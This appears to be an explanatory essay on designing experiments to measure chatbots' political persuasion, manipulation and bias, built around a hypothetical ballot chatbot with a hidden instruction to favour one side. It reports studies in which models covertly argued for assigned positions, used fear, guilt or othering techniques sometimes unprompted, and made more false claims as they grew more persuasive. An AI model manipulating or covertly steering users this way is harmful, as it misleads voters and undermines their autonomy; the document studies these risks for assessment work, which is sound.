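In a typical experiment, adults recruited online rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chat with a model for about ten minutes, and then rate their agreement again.

The experimenter first has to choose the statements. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, used 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. They took some issues from opinion polls and had a language model write others, asking for equal numbers of liberal and conservative positions. For an early set of ten, they chose issues with moderate public support, because people who already agree completely cannot move further. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, picked 60 issues on which people had proved easy to persuade. That suited their test of whether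 a warning weakens a chatbot's influence, but it makes their shift of about 13 points a poor guide to the average issue. An assessor of the ballot chatbot does not have to choose, because the issue is the rent cap.

Researchers then choose at random who talks to the persuasive chatbot. If participants chose for themselves, the people who asked about rents might already have been changing their minds. Random assignment makes large groups alike on average, even in ways that nobody measured. People who quit halfway can make the groups differ again, so Hackenburg and colleagues repeated their analysis assuming that no one who quit had changed their view, and got similar results.

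What the result means depends on the control group:

- In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the control group chatted with a model about something unrelated to politics. This shows the whole effect of a persuasive conversation.
- Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, also showed some people a campaign video. Support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower, in-state rate of college tuition rose by 20 percentage points after a chat and by 13.5 after the video, so a reader can compare the chatbot with ordinary campaigning.
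- For the ballot chatbot, the control is the same chatbot without the hidden instruction, because an honest chatbot also moves some voters.

The experimenter also has to decide whether to tell the model to persuade. Tests with that instruction show what a dishonest operator could achieve with the model, while tests without it show what ordinary users get. An assessor needs to report which instructions were used for each result, because results from a model told to persuade can look alarming even if it never behaves that way unprompted.

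Most experimenters ask the same questions before and after the conversation, as in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*. Knowing where each person started makes the estimate more precise, but participants can guess what the experimenter is looking for. Measuring behaviour helps with this, because participants have to give something up. In *AI out-persuades expert humans*, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to a model raised the average gift by 21 pence, and talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by 7 pence.

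Finally, the experimenter debriefs participants by explaining what really happened. This is necessary, but it may not undo the persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues debriefed their participants, and 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o remained a month later. An assessor should worry about this when the vote is real. If a test gave the dishonest ballot chatbot to 4,800 voters and moved 1.9% of them, it would shift about 90 votes to No. Giving an equal number of voters a version that secretly favours Yes would roughly cancel this shift, but it would mislead twice as many people. Recruiting people who cannot vote on the measure seems better, even if they care less about it.

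### Reading an odds ratio

Researchers often report these results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. Suppose an assessor gives 1,000 voters the ballot chatbot with its hidden instruction, and gives a control group of another 1,000 the same chatbot without it. In the first group, 300 people change their view to No, compared with 200 in the control group.

The odds are the number of people who changed divided by the number who did not. They are 300/700, or about 0.43, with the instruction and 200/800, or 0.25, in the control group. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 1.71. A ratio of 1 would mean the instruction made no difference.

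In this example, an odds ratio of 1.71 means that 50% more people changed their view, not 71% more. The difference is 10 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 4 points either way. The same ratio can describe a much smaller effect. If only 20 people in the control group had changed their view, a ratio of 1.71 would mean that about 34 did with the instruction, a difference of 1.4 points. The limit for the top tier was a shift of 1.9 points if 13% of voters consulted the chatbot, so an effect with this odds ratio could be above or below that limit. An assessor who publishes an odds ratio should therefore publish the control group's figure too.

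### Google DeepMind's test of Gemini 3 Pro

Canfer Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured both propensity and efficacy in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. The paper expands on results from Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro. The team ran nine studies with 10,101 people, covering public policy, finance and health in each of the United Kingdom, the United States and India.

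Participants in the policy studies considered a policy question from their own country, such as work requirements for Medicaid in the US or farm subsidies in India. In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one. In the health studies, they chose between two invented food supplements, one stronger and the other with fewer side effects.

The researchers assigned each person to one of three conditions. The control group read cards that mostly favoured one option. The covert-goal group chatted with Gemini 3 Pro, which had secret instructions to argue for one option without deceiving anyone or making things up. In the explicit-steering group, the researchers also told the model to use specific manipulative techniques. The table shows what share of the people who started out preferring the other option switched to the one that the cards or the model favoured.

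| Subject | Control (cards) | Covert goal | Explicit steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

On policy and finance, the model was clearly more persuasive than the cards, and telling it to manipulate made no reliable difference to how many people switched. The odds ratios for the covert-goal model compared with the cards were 1.83 on policy and 3.05 on finance. The cards were also one-sided, so these ratios measure how much more persuasive the chat was than a slanted summary, and the chat's total effect is probably larger.

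People's actions changed less than their opinions. In the policy studies, 34% of the control group agreed to sign a petition for the side the cards had favoured, compared with 39% in the covert-goal group and 40% under explicit steering. The share who gave up part of their bonus for a campaign group rose from 12% to 15%, a difference that could be due to chance. In finance, more people staked a real bonus on their chosen investments after talking to the model. In health, the model had no reliable effect on what people did.

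The health results depend heavily on the control group. Among people who already leaned towards the recommended supplement or had no preference, 58% became much surer after reading the cards, but only 50% did after chatting with the covert-goal model. The health cards looked like reviews from a focus group and worked far better than the finance cards, which made only 17% much surer. Participants also found the model repetitive and less knowledgeable about health, perhaps because its safety training kept it close to the information in its instructions. These results are not enough to conclude that chatbots cannot manipulate people about their health.

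India differed from the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons. For example, Indian participants in the policy and health studies were more willing to sign up or pay for things, even though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. But these comparisons include people who only read cards, and the Indian studies used different policies. The comparisons are good evidence that a result from Britain may not hold in India, but weaker evidence that the model itself affects Indians differently.

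To measure propensity, the researchers used a second language model as a judge. It read every reply in the policy studies and looked for eight techniques:

- appeals to fear
- appeals to guilt
- false promises
- false urgency or scarcity
- pressure to conform
- making people doubt their own perception
- making people doubt the sources around them
- "othering", which means painting another group as bad or blaming it unfairly

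The judge found at least one technique in 30.3% of replies under explicit steering and in 8.8% when the model had only a covert goal, so the model sometimes manipulated without being told to. These percentages are shares of replies, and each participant received at least five. If the techniques were spread randomly across replies, a rate of 8.8% per reply would mean that 37% of five-reply conversations contained at least one. An assessor therefore cannot compare the rate per reply directly with a limit on conversations, such as the 1% limit for the ballot chatbot.

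Under explicit steering, the model used manipulative techniques in more than three times as many policy replies as the covert-goal model, but it was not reliably better at changing participants' minds. Participants were less likely to change their view in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt, while othering and casting doubt on other sources were associated with more change. These are correlations, and the researchers did not adjust for the number they tested. The model might also have appealed to fear when a participant was already resisting. Still, a low rate of manipulation does not show that a model is unpersuasive, and a persuasive model may be arguing fairly.

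### What makes a model persuasive, and the cost in accuracy

The number of facts a model offers might explain its success if manipulation does not. Hackenburg and colleagues gave models one of eight persuasion strategies. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for telling it only to be as persuasive as it could. Storytelling and appeals to the user's moral values did less well. On average, each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion.

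They also found that a model's size mattered less than many people had feared. Training with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o thought to be the same size differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently in the later stages. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point.

An inexpensive technique also worked surprisingly well on small models. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model on earlier conversations to predict which reply would persuade most, then used it to choose from at least twelve candidates at each turn. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, matching a version of GPT-4o. The safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice covers only the most advanced models, so it would not apply to a small model used this way in a campaign.

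Greater persuasiveness came with lower accuracy. Across all the conversations, an AI fact-checker rated 81% of claims as accurate. For the more persuasive version of GPT-4o, the figure was 62% when researchers told it to rely on facts and 78% under the other strategies. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions moved people by almost 16 points, and about 30% of their claims were inaccurate.

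The false claims seem to be a by-product of making so many claims, and probably aren't what persuades people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up facts, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. More worryingly, *AI out-persuades expert humans* found that the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether the participant felt their partner had lied.

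Instructing a model to use facts doesn't always make it more persuasive. Chen and colleagues gave the same fact-based instruction to four models, and it reduced the persuasive effect of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from 17 points to 13. An assessor who tries only one instruction could therefore rank the models in the wrong order. Chen and colleagues found Anthropic's Claude models the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least, though even Grok was more persuasive than the campaign videos.

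Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested support for candidates instead of policies. They ran experiments around the 2024 presidential election in the United States and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. In the American experiment, as *AI chatbots can persuade voters* describes it, more than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump and had instructions to stay respectful and factual. The conversations changed people's preferences more than video advertisements usually do. They worked especially well on people who had opposed the candidate, and arguments about policy worked better than arguments about personality, according to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*

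Lin and colleagues also found that models made more inaccurate claims when they argued for right-wing candidates. In a comment that Nature Asia quotes, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai suggest that such persuasion can exploit "imbalances in what the models 'know'". The overall error rate alone would hide this difference, but an assessor who reported it would need to be very sure of the fact-checking, because half the public would suspect the fact-checker of bias.

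### Can an AI judge recognise manipulation?

Nobody can read hundreds of thousands of chatbot replies by hand, so these studies depend on AI judges. The judges need testing too.

Hackenburg and colleagues compared their fact-checker with two professional human fact-checkers on 198 messages. The accuracy scores had a correlation of 0.84, where 1 would be perfect. This is reassuring, but it shows only that their fact-checker and the professionals ranked the messages in a similar order. A fact-checker that scored every message 20 points too low could still have a perfect correlation.

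Manipulation is harder to recognise than factual error. Akbulut's team first tested their judge on clear examples labelled by academic experts. Its labels matched the experts' 94.8% of the time. It caught 93.8% of the manipulative replies, and 92.8% of the replies it flagged were manipulative. These figures imply that it wrongly flagged nearly 5% of the non-manipulative replies. At that rate, about half of the 8.8% in the experiment would be false alarms. Its false-alarm rate there was probably lower, because it flagged only 1.9% of replies in simulated conversations where the model had no side to argue.

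The team then collected harder cases from replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged. Two people labelled each reply, and the judge agreed with the human labels only 57% of the time. These cases were chosen to be difficult, so 57% doesn't measure the judge's accuracy in normal use. But borderline replies are the ones a company and a regulator would argue about.

Human judges did not settle the matter either. In a small sample of hard cases, the experts agreed with the AI judge slightly more than with laypeople, with scores of 0.15 and −0.05 respectively on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Akbulut and her co-authors think this suggests that the judge has learned something stable. But 0.15 is weak support for that, and such a low score may simply mean that people disagree about what counts as an appeal to fear.

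This affects the threshold for the ballot chatbot, which needs correction if testers find manipulation in 1% of conversations. A judge that wrongly flagged 2% of honest replies would put every chatbot over the limit. An assessor could use the judge to find suspicious replies, but people would have to check each one and also read a random sample of the replies the judge passed. The narrower definition of manipulation helps because it is easier to check whether a chatbot misquoted the measure than whether it exaggerated a danger.

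### Swapping the sides

An experiment can favour one political side even if everyone involved tries to be fair, most simply through its choice of topics. If an agency tests only claims that are popular on the left, it will learn how well chatbots promote left-wing views but not right-wing ones. Balancing the list, as Hackenburg and colleagues did, helps a lot, but somebody still has to decide which positions are liberal and which are conservative. In the rent debate, supporters and opponents of the cap could each write half of the test questions.

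Tests can also cover only one side of a topic. In their first study, Chen and colleagues had models argue only for the immigration policy and only against a higher minimum wage. They acknowledged that some models might do better on the other side, and in a second study they had the models argue both ways. A one-sided test of the ballot chatbot could find a shift towards No without showing whether the chatbot can move people just as far towards Yes.

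The remedy is to run the test again with the model arguing the other side, while keeping the model, the conversation length and the wording of the instruction the same. The assessor should also randomly assign which side each participant hears. Some experimenters always have the model argue against the participant's existing view, which leaves people more room to change their minds. But then supporters hear one case and opponents hear the other, so any difference in the results could come from the audience instead of the arguments.

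Velez and colleagues had a chatbot argue covertly for or against a universal basic income over eight weeks. Arguments for a basic income were easier to slip into everyday conversations than arguments against it. Participants assigned to hear the case for it had an average of 3.0 conversations that mentioned it, compared with 1.8 for those assigned to hear the case against. Covert persuasion also had a larger effect on opponents than on supporters, but in a single open conversation supporters moved almost twice as far as opponents. People who saw only the covert results or only the open ones might therefore reach opposite conclusions about which side of the debate chatbots threaten.

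An AI judge needs the same check, because the definitions it applies leave room for political opinion. Akbulut's team define an appeal to fear as exaggerating real dangers or inventing new ones, and scapegoating as laying blame "unfairly". Suppose one chatbot tells a tenant, "If the cap passes, your landlord will sell up and you will lose your home," and another says, "If the cap fails, your landlord will raise the rent and you will lose your home." A judge that flags only one of these is biased on rent caps. A similar test for othering could pair a message that calls landlords greedy with one that calls tenants selfish.

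Language models seem to react to political cues of this kind. *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026) had models play social media users and decide whether to endorse messages that used persuasion techniques. Giving a model a left-wing or right-wing persona made its endorsements more polarised, and they also varied with the topic and the technique. The models were not judging manipulation, so this is only indirect evidence that an AI judge would lean to one side.

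To test the judge for bias, an assessor could write 200 matched pairs of messages and show the judge each message separately. Pairs in which it flags both messages or neither don't help detect bias. Suppose it flags only the No message in 30 pairs and only the Yes message in 10. An unbiased judge would produce a split at least that lopsided in about two of every thousand tests, so the assessor should not use this judge until it has been fixed.

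Matched pairs are never perfectly equal, because one danger may be more likely than the other. Some pairs could therefore concern an invented dispute in an invented town, about which the judge has no outside evidence. A judge could also pass the test and still be inaccurate, for example by labeling everything on both sides manipulative.

### Do laboratory results hold in ordinary life?

Sceptics have good reasons to doubt that these numbers apply to real elections. One is that experimenters pay people for their attention. In *AI out-persuades expert humans*, the median persuasive conversation lasted 14 minutes, and few people would spend that long arguing about policy with a chatbot for nothing. Hackenburg and colleagues' participants had to complete only two exchanges to earn their fee but went on for an average of seven. This shows that people find such conversations fairly engaging once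 they have started, but not that they would start one unpaid.

Participants may also say what they think the experimenter wants to hear, but the evidence against this is better. *AI out-persuades expert humans* followed up with participants in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, and found that a small part of the effect remained. Politeness to an experimenter should not last that long. The charity donations also suggest a real change, although people were giving away a £1 bonus they had only just received.

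The same follow-up also supports the sceptics' point that the effects fade. Among the 2,782 people who answered again, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. Lin and colleagues found that roughly a third of their effect remained several weeks later, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*. Fading matters a great deal for a campaign that starts a year before the vote, but much less when a voter asks about the rent cap while filling in the ballot.

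The strongest evidence for the sceptics is that a covertly persuasive chatbot failed to reach many of its users. Velez and colleagues chose a topic that would come up naturally, but after five weeks only a third of the people in the covert group had seen the chatbot mention a basic income. The team then added economic news and suggested questions to the product, but 40% still hadn't seen a mention by the end. Even among people who had, the estimated effect was about a fifth as large as that of one open conversation. Brief asides in a chat about something else seem to persuade weakly, even when there are many of them.

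Their experiment may understate what a determined company could do. They used only a cautious instruction and did not train the model to persuade, and participants knew they were in a study. What people know can make a large difference. When Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed people the chatbot's persuasive instructions, the effect fell from about 13 points to 6.3, while merely labeling the content as AI-generated did not change it. Lin and colleagues' participants also knew what the model was trying to do, so a chatbot that hides its purpose might be more persuasive than theirs in a conversation of the same length.

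Velez and colleagues conclude that assessors should measure how often persuasive content reaches people as well as how well it works. They cite Anthropic's figures, which show that about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026 concerned elections or voting. Assessors need the share of voters who had at least one such conversation, which could be much higher. For the ballot chatbot, that share could matter more than a precise laboratory result. If the hidden instruction shifts the people who ask about the measure by 10 points and 13% of voters ask, it moves 1.3% of all votes. The total would still exceed the 0.25% limit if the laboratory had overstated the effect fivefold. If only 1% of voters ask, the instruction moves 0.1% of votes, and the total would stay below the limit even if the true effect were twice as large.

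## Judging a model's influence without choosing the right opinion

An assessor can't tell from the size of the ballot chatbot's effect on votes, however precisely measured, whether the voters learned something or gave in to a lopsided argument. An assessor who knew the right answer on rent caps could check whether the voters had moved towards it, but one who wants to stay out of that debate needs something else to compare the chatbot with.

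### Nine points one way, five the other

Suppose an assessor randomly assigns each voter one of two versions of a chatbot, a Yes version that argues for the cap or a No version that argues against it. The Yes version moves opinion 9 points toward the cap on a 100-point scale, and the No version moves it 5 points the other way. Each estimate has a standard error of 1 point, which is roughly how much it would typically differ from the true effect across many repeats of the experiment.

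The gap is 4 points. Because the two groups are separate, the standard error of the gap is the square root of 1² + 1², or about 1.4, so the gap is about 2.8 standard errors. If the chatbot were equally persuasive on both sides, a gap that large would turn up in about five experiments in a thousand. The assessor can be fairly confident that the difference is real. (Someone who tested 20 issues would have about a 9% chance of finding at least one such gap by luck, so an assessor should always publish the number of issues tested.)

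But a real difference doesn't prove bias, because a perfectly fair chatbot could produce one too. One side may simply have better arguments. Voters may have had more room to move towards Yes. If average support for the cap started at 35 out of 100, it could rise by 65 points but fall by only 35, and both versions would have covered about 14% of the available distance. Or the No campaign may have been advertising for weeks, so voters had already heard its case.

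The voters also shape the conversations. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) points out that random assignment shows the effect of being assigned to a type of conversation, not the effect of the conversation's content. In its example, a 40-year-old therapist and a 22-year-old internet troll are both assigned to the "incivil" condition of an experiment on political chats, where they would presumably have very different conversations. So an assessor who attributes the gap in the rent experiment to one particular argument is guessing.

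The assessor could learn more by giving other voters the two campaigns' own leaflets. If the leaflets move opinion by 8 points for Yes and 4 for No, the chatbot has probably added no slant. If they move it by 6 points each way, the chatbot looks biased. But this comparison combines four estimates, so its standard error is 2 points. The 4-point difference is only twice that, and the assessor would want a bigger experiment before alleging bias. A chatbot that moves opinion equally in both directions can also be biased. If the leaflets move people by 9 points for Yes and 5 for No, a chatbot that moves them by 7 each way may be holding back the Yes case.

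The result depends on who wrote the leaflets, because they are the reference point. If the No campaign wrote weak leaflets, a fair chatbot would look biased towards No.

### Comparing a chatbot with citizens who deliberate

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s, as its reference point. Organisers poll a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, have them discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts, and then poll them again. Few people would call the resulting changes of opinion manipulation. If a chatbot changes opinions in a similar pattern, that is some reason to think its influence is healthy, whichever way the opinions moved.

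The team used four American polls from 2019 to 2023, which contained 65 proposals. Some concerned taxes, benefits, energy and voting rules, but more than half were about how chatbots should behave. The team then recruited 4,088 Americans online and assigned each one of 12 topics and one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. About three-quarters discussed their topic with the model, and the rest talked to it about travel. The team did not tell any model to persuade, and its only instruction to those discussing policy was not to reveal their name or maker.

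The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average, and 44% of participants reported afterwards that they had changed their views. The benchmark instead uses the average change in support for each proposal. Proposals that gained more support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain more after the chats. If there were no real link, a pattern at least this strong would appear by chance about 2% of the time for the questions on American policy (p = 0.02) and 1% for the questions on chatbots (p = 0.01). People who talked about travel showed no such link, so discussing the topic seems to have made the difference.

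Unlike deliberation, the chats did not bring people's opinions closer together. In the original polls, the standard deviation of opinions, a measure of spread, fell by 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 10 after deliberation. After the chats, it rose by 0.11 on American policy and 0.10 on chatbots. That rise was statistically significant, but its difference from the control group was not (p = 0.07), so the policy discussions may not have caused it. The distance between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points in the deliberative polls and barely changed after the chats. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that models may tell users what they want to hear more than a stranger with opposing views would. They did not test this explanation, but it is plausible for a conversation without an opponent.

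These results are encouraging, but an assessor can learn little from them about any single issue. A correlation across dozens of proposals can hold even if a model strongly influences opinion on one of them, possibly the rent cap. It would also hold if the model made people a point more favourable to every proposal, because a uniform shift doesn't change a correlation.

Hewitt and colleagues call the benchmark procedural because people only have to agree that deliberation is a fair way to change minds. That is a good reason to trust the polls. But the benchmark compares changes in opinion, not how the models caused them, so a chatbot that frightened people into the deliberators' view would pass. Hewitt and colleagues accept that similar changes in opinion do not imply similar mechanisms.

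Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge other limits too. Experts have to choose what goes into the briefings, and nobody can make that choice from a neutral standpoint. All the data are American, and the ideal of deliberation comes from Western liberal democracy. Polls also go out of date, and the team left out immigration because the relevant facts had changed since the last poll on it. A chatbot might even do better than the deliberators, for example by supplying a fact that their briefing lacked. Hewitt and colleagues therefore recommend that developers investigate large divergences from the benchmark one at a time rather than train models to match it. They worry most about divergences that would benefit the model's maker.

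To apply this standard to the referendum, somebody would first have to hold a deliberative poll on the rent cap. Whoever wrote the poll's briefing would set the standard for every chatbot, so both campaigns would need to approve the briefing.

### Testing whether a model treats both sides alike

Developers mostly use a cheaper method that needs no participants. They send a model politically mirrored requests, such as one for an essay in favour of the rent cap and another for an essay against it, and compare the replies.

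OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a looser version, with about 500 questions. They cover 100 topics, each in five versions that run from "liberal charged" through neutral to "conservative charged". On immigration, the charged liberal question complains of "racist border militarization", and the charged conservative one begins "Our country is being invaded". Another model grades each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased, and looks for five faults:

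- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side where several are legitimate
- refusing to answer without a good reason

The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors, the worst of which scored 0.138. They did well on neutral and mildly slanted questions and less well on charged ones. Charged liberal questions made the answers more biased than charged conservative ones did. OpenAI also applied the grader to a sample of real use and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias. Most responses have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political ones could be much higher. If one response in 200 were political, it could be as high as 2%.

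OpenAI chose the reference point itself. Its staff wrote sample answers based on the Model Spec, the company's document on how its models should behave, and used them to develop and check the grader. Even these answers do not score zero. The grader, GPT-5 thinking, is also one of the models under test, so it may miss flaws in its own answers. The test leaves out web search, although a voter who asks about a ballot measure may well get an answer based on a search. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* mentions feedback sessions with civil-society groups across the political spectrum, but the company still decides what to do with the feedback.

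Anthropic's test for political bias pairs left-leaning requests with right-leaning ones. According to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025), the score reflects how well a model engages with opposing perspectives and how often it refuses to answer. Axios also quotes Anthropic acknowledging that there is no agreed definition of political bias or agreed way to measure it. Fortune reported in November 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (97%) and xAI's Grok 4 (96%) but ahead of GPT-5 (89%) and Meta's Llama 4 (66%).

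In April, Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reported even-handedness scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In May, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.8 was substantially more likely than Opus 4.7 to acknowledge opposing perspectives in political discussions, so a high score evidently leaves room for improvement. A model could also treat the two sides of the rent debate identically by writing an equally one-sided essay for each, and every voter would still read only one of them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 shows that the company was still testing for even-handedness in September.

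Fortune also reports that Claude's system prompt includes an instruction to be able to pass an "Ideological Turing Test", which means describing a position so well that its supporters would accept the description. This test suggests a better reference point than a company's sample answers. Tenants' groups could judge the chatbot's case for Yes and landlords' groups could judge its case for No, and neither would have to judge the opposing case.

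A test also needs realistic requests. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that seeking information, writing and working on documents made up 89.5% of users' turns in political conversations with AI. Few of these turns are likely to resemble a question from a furious user about the border.

For *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) extracted 212 political issues and 3,916 templates, such as "write a blog about", from real requests for writing help in records of chatbot conversations. They worded each issue in neutral, positive and negative terms and combined these versions with the templates to make 2.49 million prompts. They ran 636,000 of the prompts on eight models and had a language model rate the stance of each reply on a five-point scale.

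When the wording was neutral, every model had a usual stance on more than 70% of the issues, meaning that at least half of its replies fell at the same point on the scale. The usual stance was often balanced, which makes this figure less alarming. GPT-4o-mini, for example, had a usual stance on 180 issues and leaned for or against on 111 of them. Röttger and colleagues also compared the models' stances with opinion polls on 20 issues and found every model closer to Democratic voters than to Republican ones. The models date from late 2024, so newer ones may score differently.

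A consistent stance is not always a fault. The issues include domestic violence and white supremacy, and almost everyone wants a model to oppose both. Somebody therefore has to separate the settled issues from the contested ones before interpreting the results, and that choice is itself political. Voters' opinions are not a neutral reference point either. If most voters misunderstood how the rent cap worked, a chatbot that corrected them would appear to disagree with the public.

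### Is neutrality possible?

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) argues that no chatbot can be fully neutral. Even a moderate position between left and right is a political view. Silence favours whichever side is already stronger. If chatbots refused to discuss the rent cap, for example, the campaign with the bigger advertising budget would benefit. Nobody can fully verify neutrality either, because the consequences of an answer are uncertain and the intent behind it is hidden. People with opinions also produce and select the training data, and a model that is neutral on average can still be biased in a particular answer.

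They also doubt that neutrality is always desirable. It respects people's freedom to make up their own minds, but many users prefer a model that shares their views, and companies have free-speech rights of their own. Some political viewpoints may also have better evidence than others, so treating them all equally could mean including misinformation.

Fisher and colleagues conclude, more mildly than their title suggests, that neutrality comes in degrees and developers can approximate it. They describe eight ways to do this and rate each one on utility, safety, clarity, fairness and user agency (users' control over what information they get). The table shows each approach applied to a question about the rent cap.

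| Approach | What the voter gets | Where Fisher and colleagues find it weak |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | No answer | Utility, user agency |
| Avoidance | Related facts, such as the current average rent | Clarity, user agency |
| Reasonable pluralism | All the reasonable views | Safety, clarity |
| Output transparency | An answer with a label describing its slant | Safety, fairness |
| Uniform neutrality | The same answer whoever asks | User agency |
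| Reflective neutrality | An answer that matches the voter's own politics | Safety, fairness |
| System transparency | A model whose general slant is public | Safety, fairness |
| Neutrality through diversity | A choice of models with different slants | Safety, clarity |

Neutrality through diversity may work less well in practice than the table implies, because a voter who switches chatbots may not get a different slant. Röttger and colleagues found very similar biases across models. Hewitt and colleagues found that the six models they tested had similar effects on opinion, even though participants rated GPT-5 well below the others.

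The argument is strong against anyone who claims to know the exactly neutral answer on rents, but much weaker against comparisons. An assessor can show that a chatbot adds three caveats to the Yes case and none to the No case without knowing how many a neutral answer would have. Fisher and colleagues could point out that equal treatment also rests on particular values, such as tolerance, but supporters and opponents of a rent cap can both accept those values.

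Their point about evidence is harder to answer. A test that rewards equal treatment also rewards a chatbot for inventing doubts about a well-supported claim to match the doubts about a weak one. The danger is greatest for factual questions, such as whether the cap applies to new buildings, because the text of the measure contains a right answer. Testers should therefore use mirrored requests to compare arguments, and check facts separately.

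### Whether people end up knowing more

A model's influence on factual matters can be judged by measuring what people know. If people believe more true statements and fewer false ones after using a chatbot, it has informed them, whatever they now think about policy. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) tested this with 2,858 people in the United Kingdom. In the main experiment, 1,147 participants rated true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19, researched two of the four topics with either a chatbot or a search engine, and then rated the statements again.

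On the topics people had researched, their belief in true statements rose relative to their belief in false ones, by almost the same amount with chatbots as with search. Chatbot users finished in about 18 minutes, compared with 20 for search users. Taylor and Richey, in *AI chatbots and political learning*, found similar results in two American experiments on crime rates and vaccine safety. People who used ChatGPT learned more than people with no help, but their gains were broadly similar to those of people who used Google.

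The British result is less certain than the paper's title suggests. On the statistical model's scale, research improved people's beliefs by 0.26, and the estimated difference between chatbots and search was 0.02. But the plausible range for that difference was −0.09 to 0.13, wider than the ±0.05 that Luettgau and colleagues had set in advance as negligible. The difference could therefore be up to half as large as the gain.

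In a separate experiment with 1,711 people, the researchers told GPT-4o either to be persuasive or to support whatever the user already believed. Neither instruction made a detectable difference to what people learned. However, the persuasive version argued for a side the researchers had picked at random, so the average would barely change if it pushed some people towards a true statement and others away from it.

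After researching a topic, people agreed more with progressive views on it and less with conservative ones, and the shift was about as large with search as with chatbots. Accurate information may have happened to favour progressive views on these four topics, chatbots and websites may both lean progressive, or the researchers may have chosen statements that did. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, but it does suggest that comparing chatbots with a search engine can hide a slant that both share.

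Someone also has to choose the facts. Luettgau and colleagues took their true statements from reports by reputable British think tanks with different political orientations. That gives some balance, but most of the researchers worked for the AI Security Institute, so a government body had a large part in choosing what counted as knowledge. For a ballot measure, the official voter guide is a simpler source. Ash and colleagues gave the guide to a chatbot, BallotBot, and compared the chatbot with a digital version of the guide. BallotBot helped voters answer in-depth questions and made them less overconfident.

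A voter can learn a great deal from a chatbot and still end up with a one-sided picture if it teaches only the facts that help one campaign. A quiz could detect this. Suppose the Yes and No campaigns each name ten facts that they want voters to know, and both accept all twenty as true. An honest chatbot raises the average score by three on each list, while a dishonest one raises it by five on the No list and one on the Yes list. Both raise the total score by six, so an assessor who looked only at the total would miss the slant.

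A model can also inform people without improving their reasoning. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that conversations with AI corrected false beliefs but did not lastingly improve people's ability to tell real news from fake. A voter might learn exactly what the rent cap says and still be no better at recognizing the next misleading advertisement.

### Could a state impose any of these standards?

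A government could use all of these standards to study chatbots. Requiring companies to meet one is much harder to justify.

A deliberative standard would be the hardest to impose. The law would have to require chatbots to move opinion roughly as a deliberative poll had moved it, which would make one panel's conclusions the official target for private conversations. American courts would almost certainly reject this, because the Supreme Court reasoned in *Moody* that a state may not impose the balance of views it prefers. In Europe, it would cross the line Husovec draws, because compliance would depend on which lawful opinions users ended up with. A government could still pay for a poll, have an independent body run it, and publish how the chatbots compare.

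Requiring even-handedness is less neutral than it seems, because a state that demanded a score of 90% would have to approve the topics, choose the grader and decide which views deserve equal treatment. A government that supports a rent cap could leave rents off the list of topics. The US federal order on ideological neutrality shows how easily such a list can be one-sided, since it names only ideas associated with the left.

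If companies had to publish the results of existing tests, they would still choose how to test their models, and might choose flattering methods. GPT-5 ranked behind three rivals in Anthropic's test but was rated nearly objective on ordinary questions in OpenAI's own test. Outsiders could see why the results differ if companies published the prompts and the grader's instructions along with the score.

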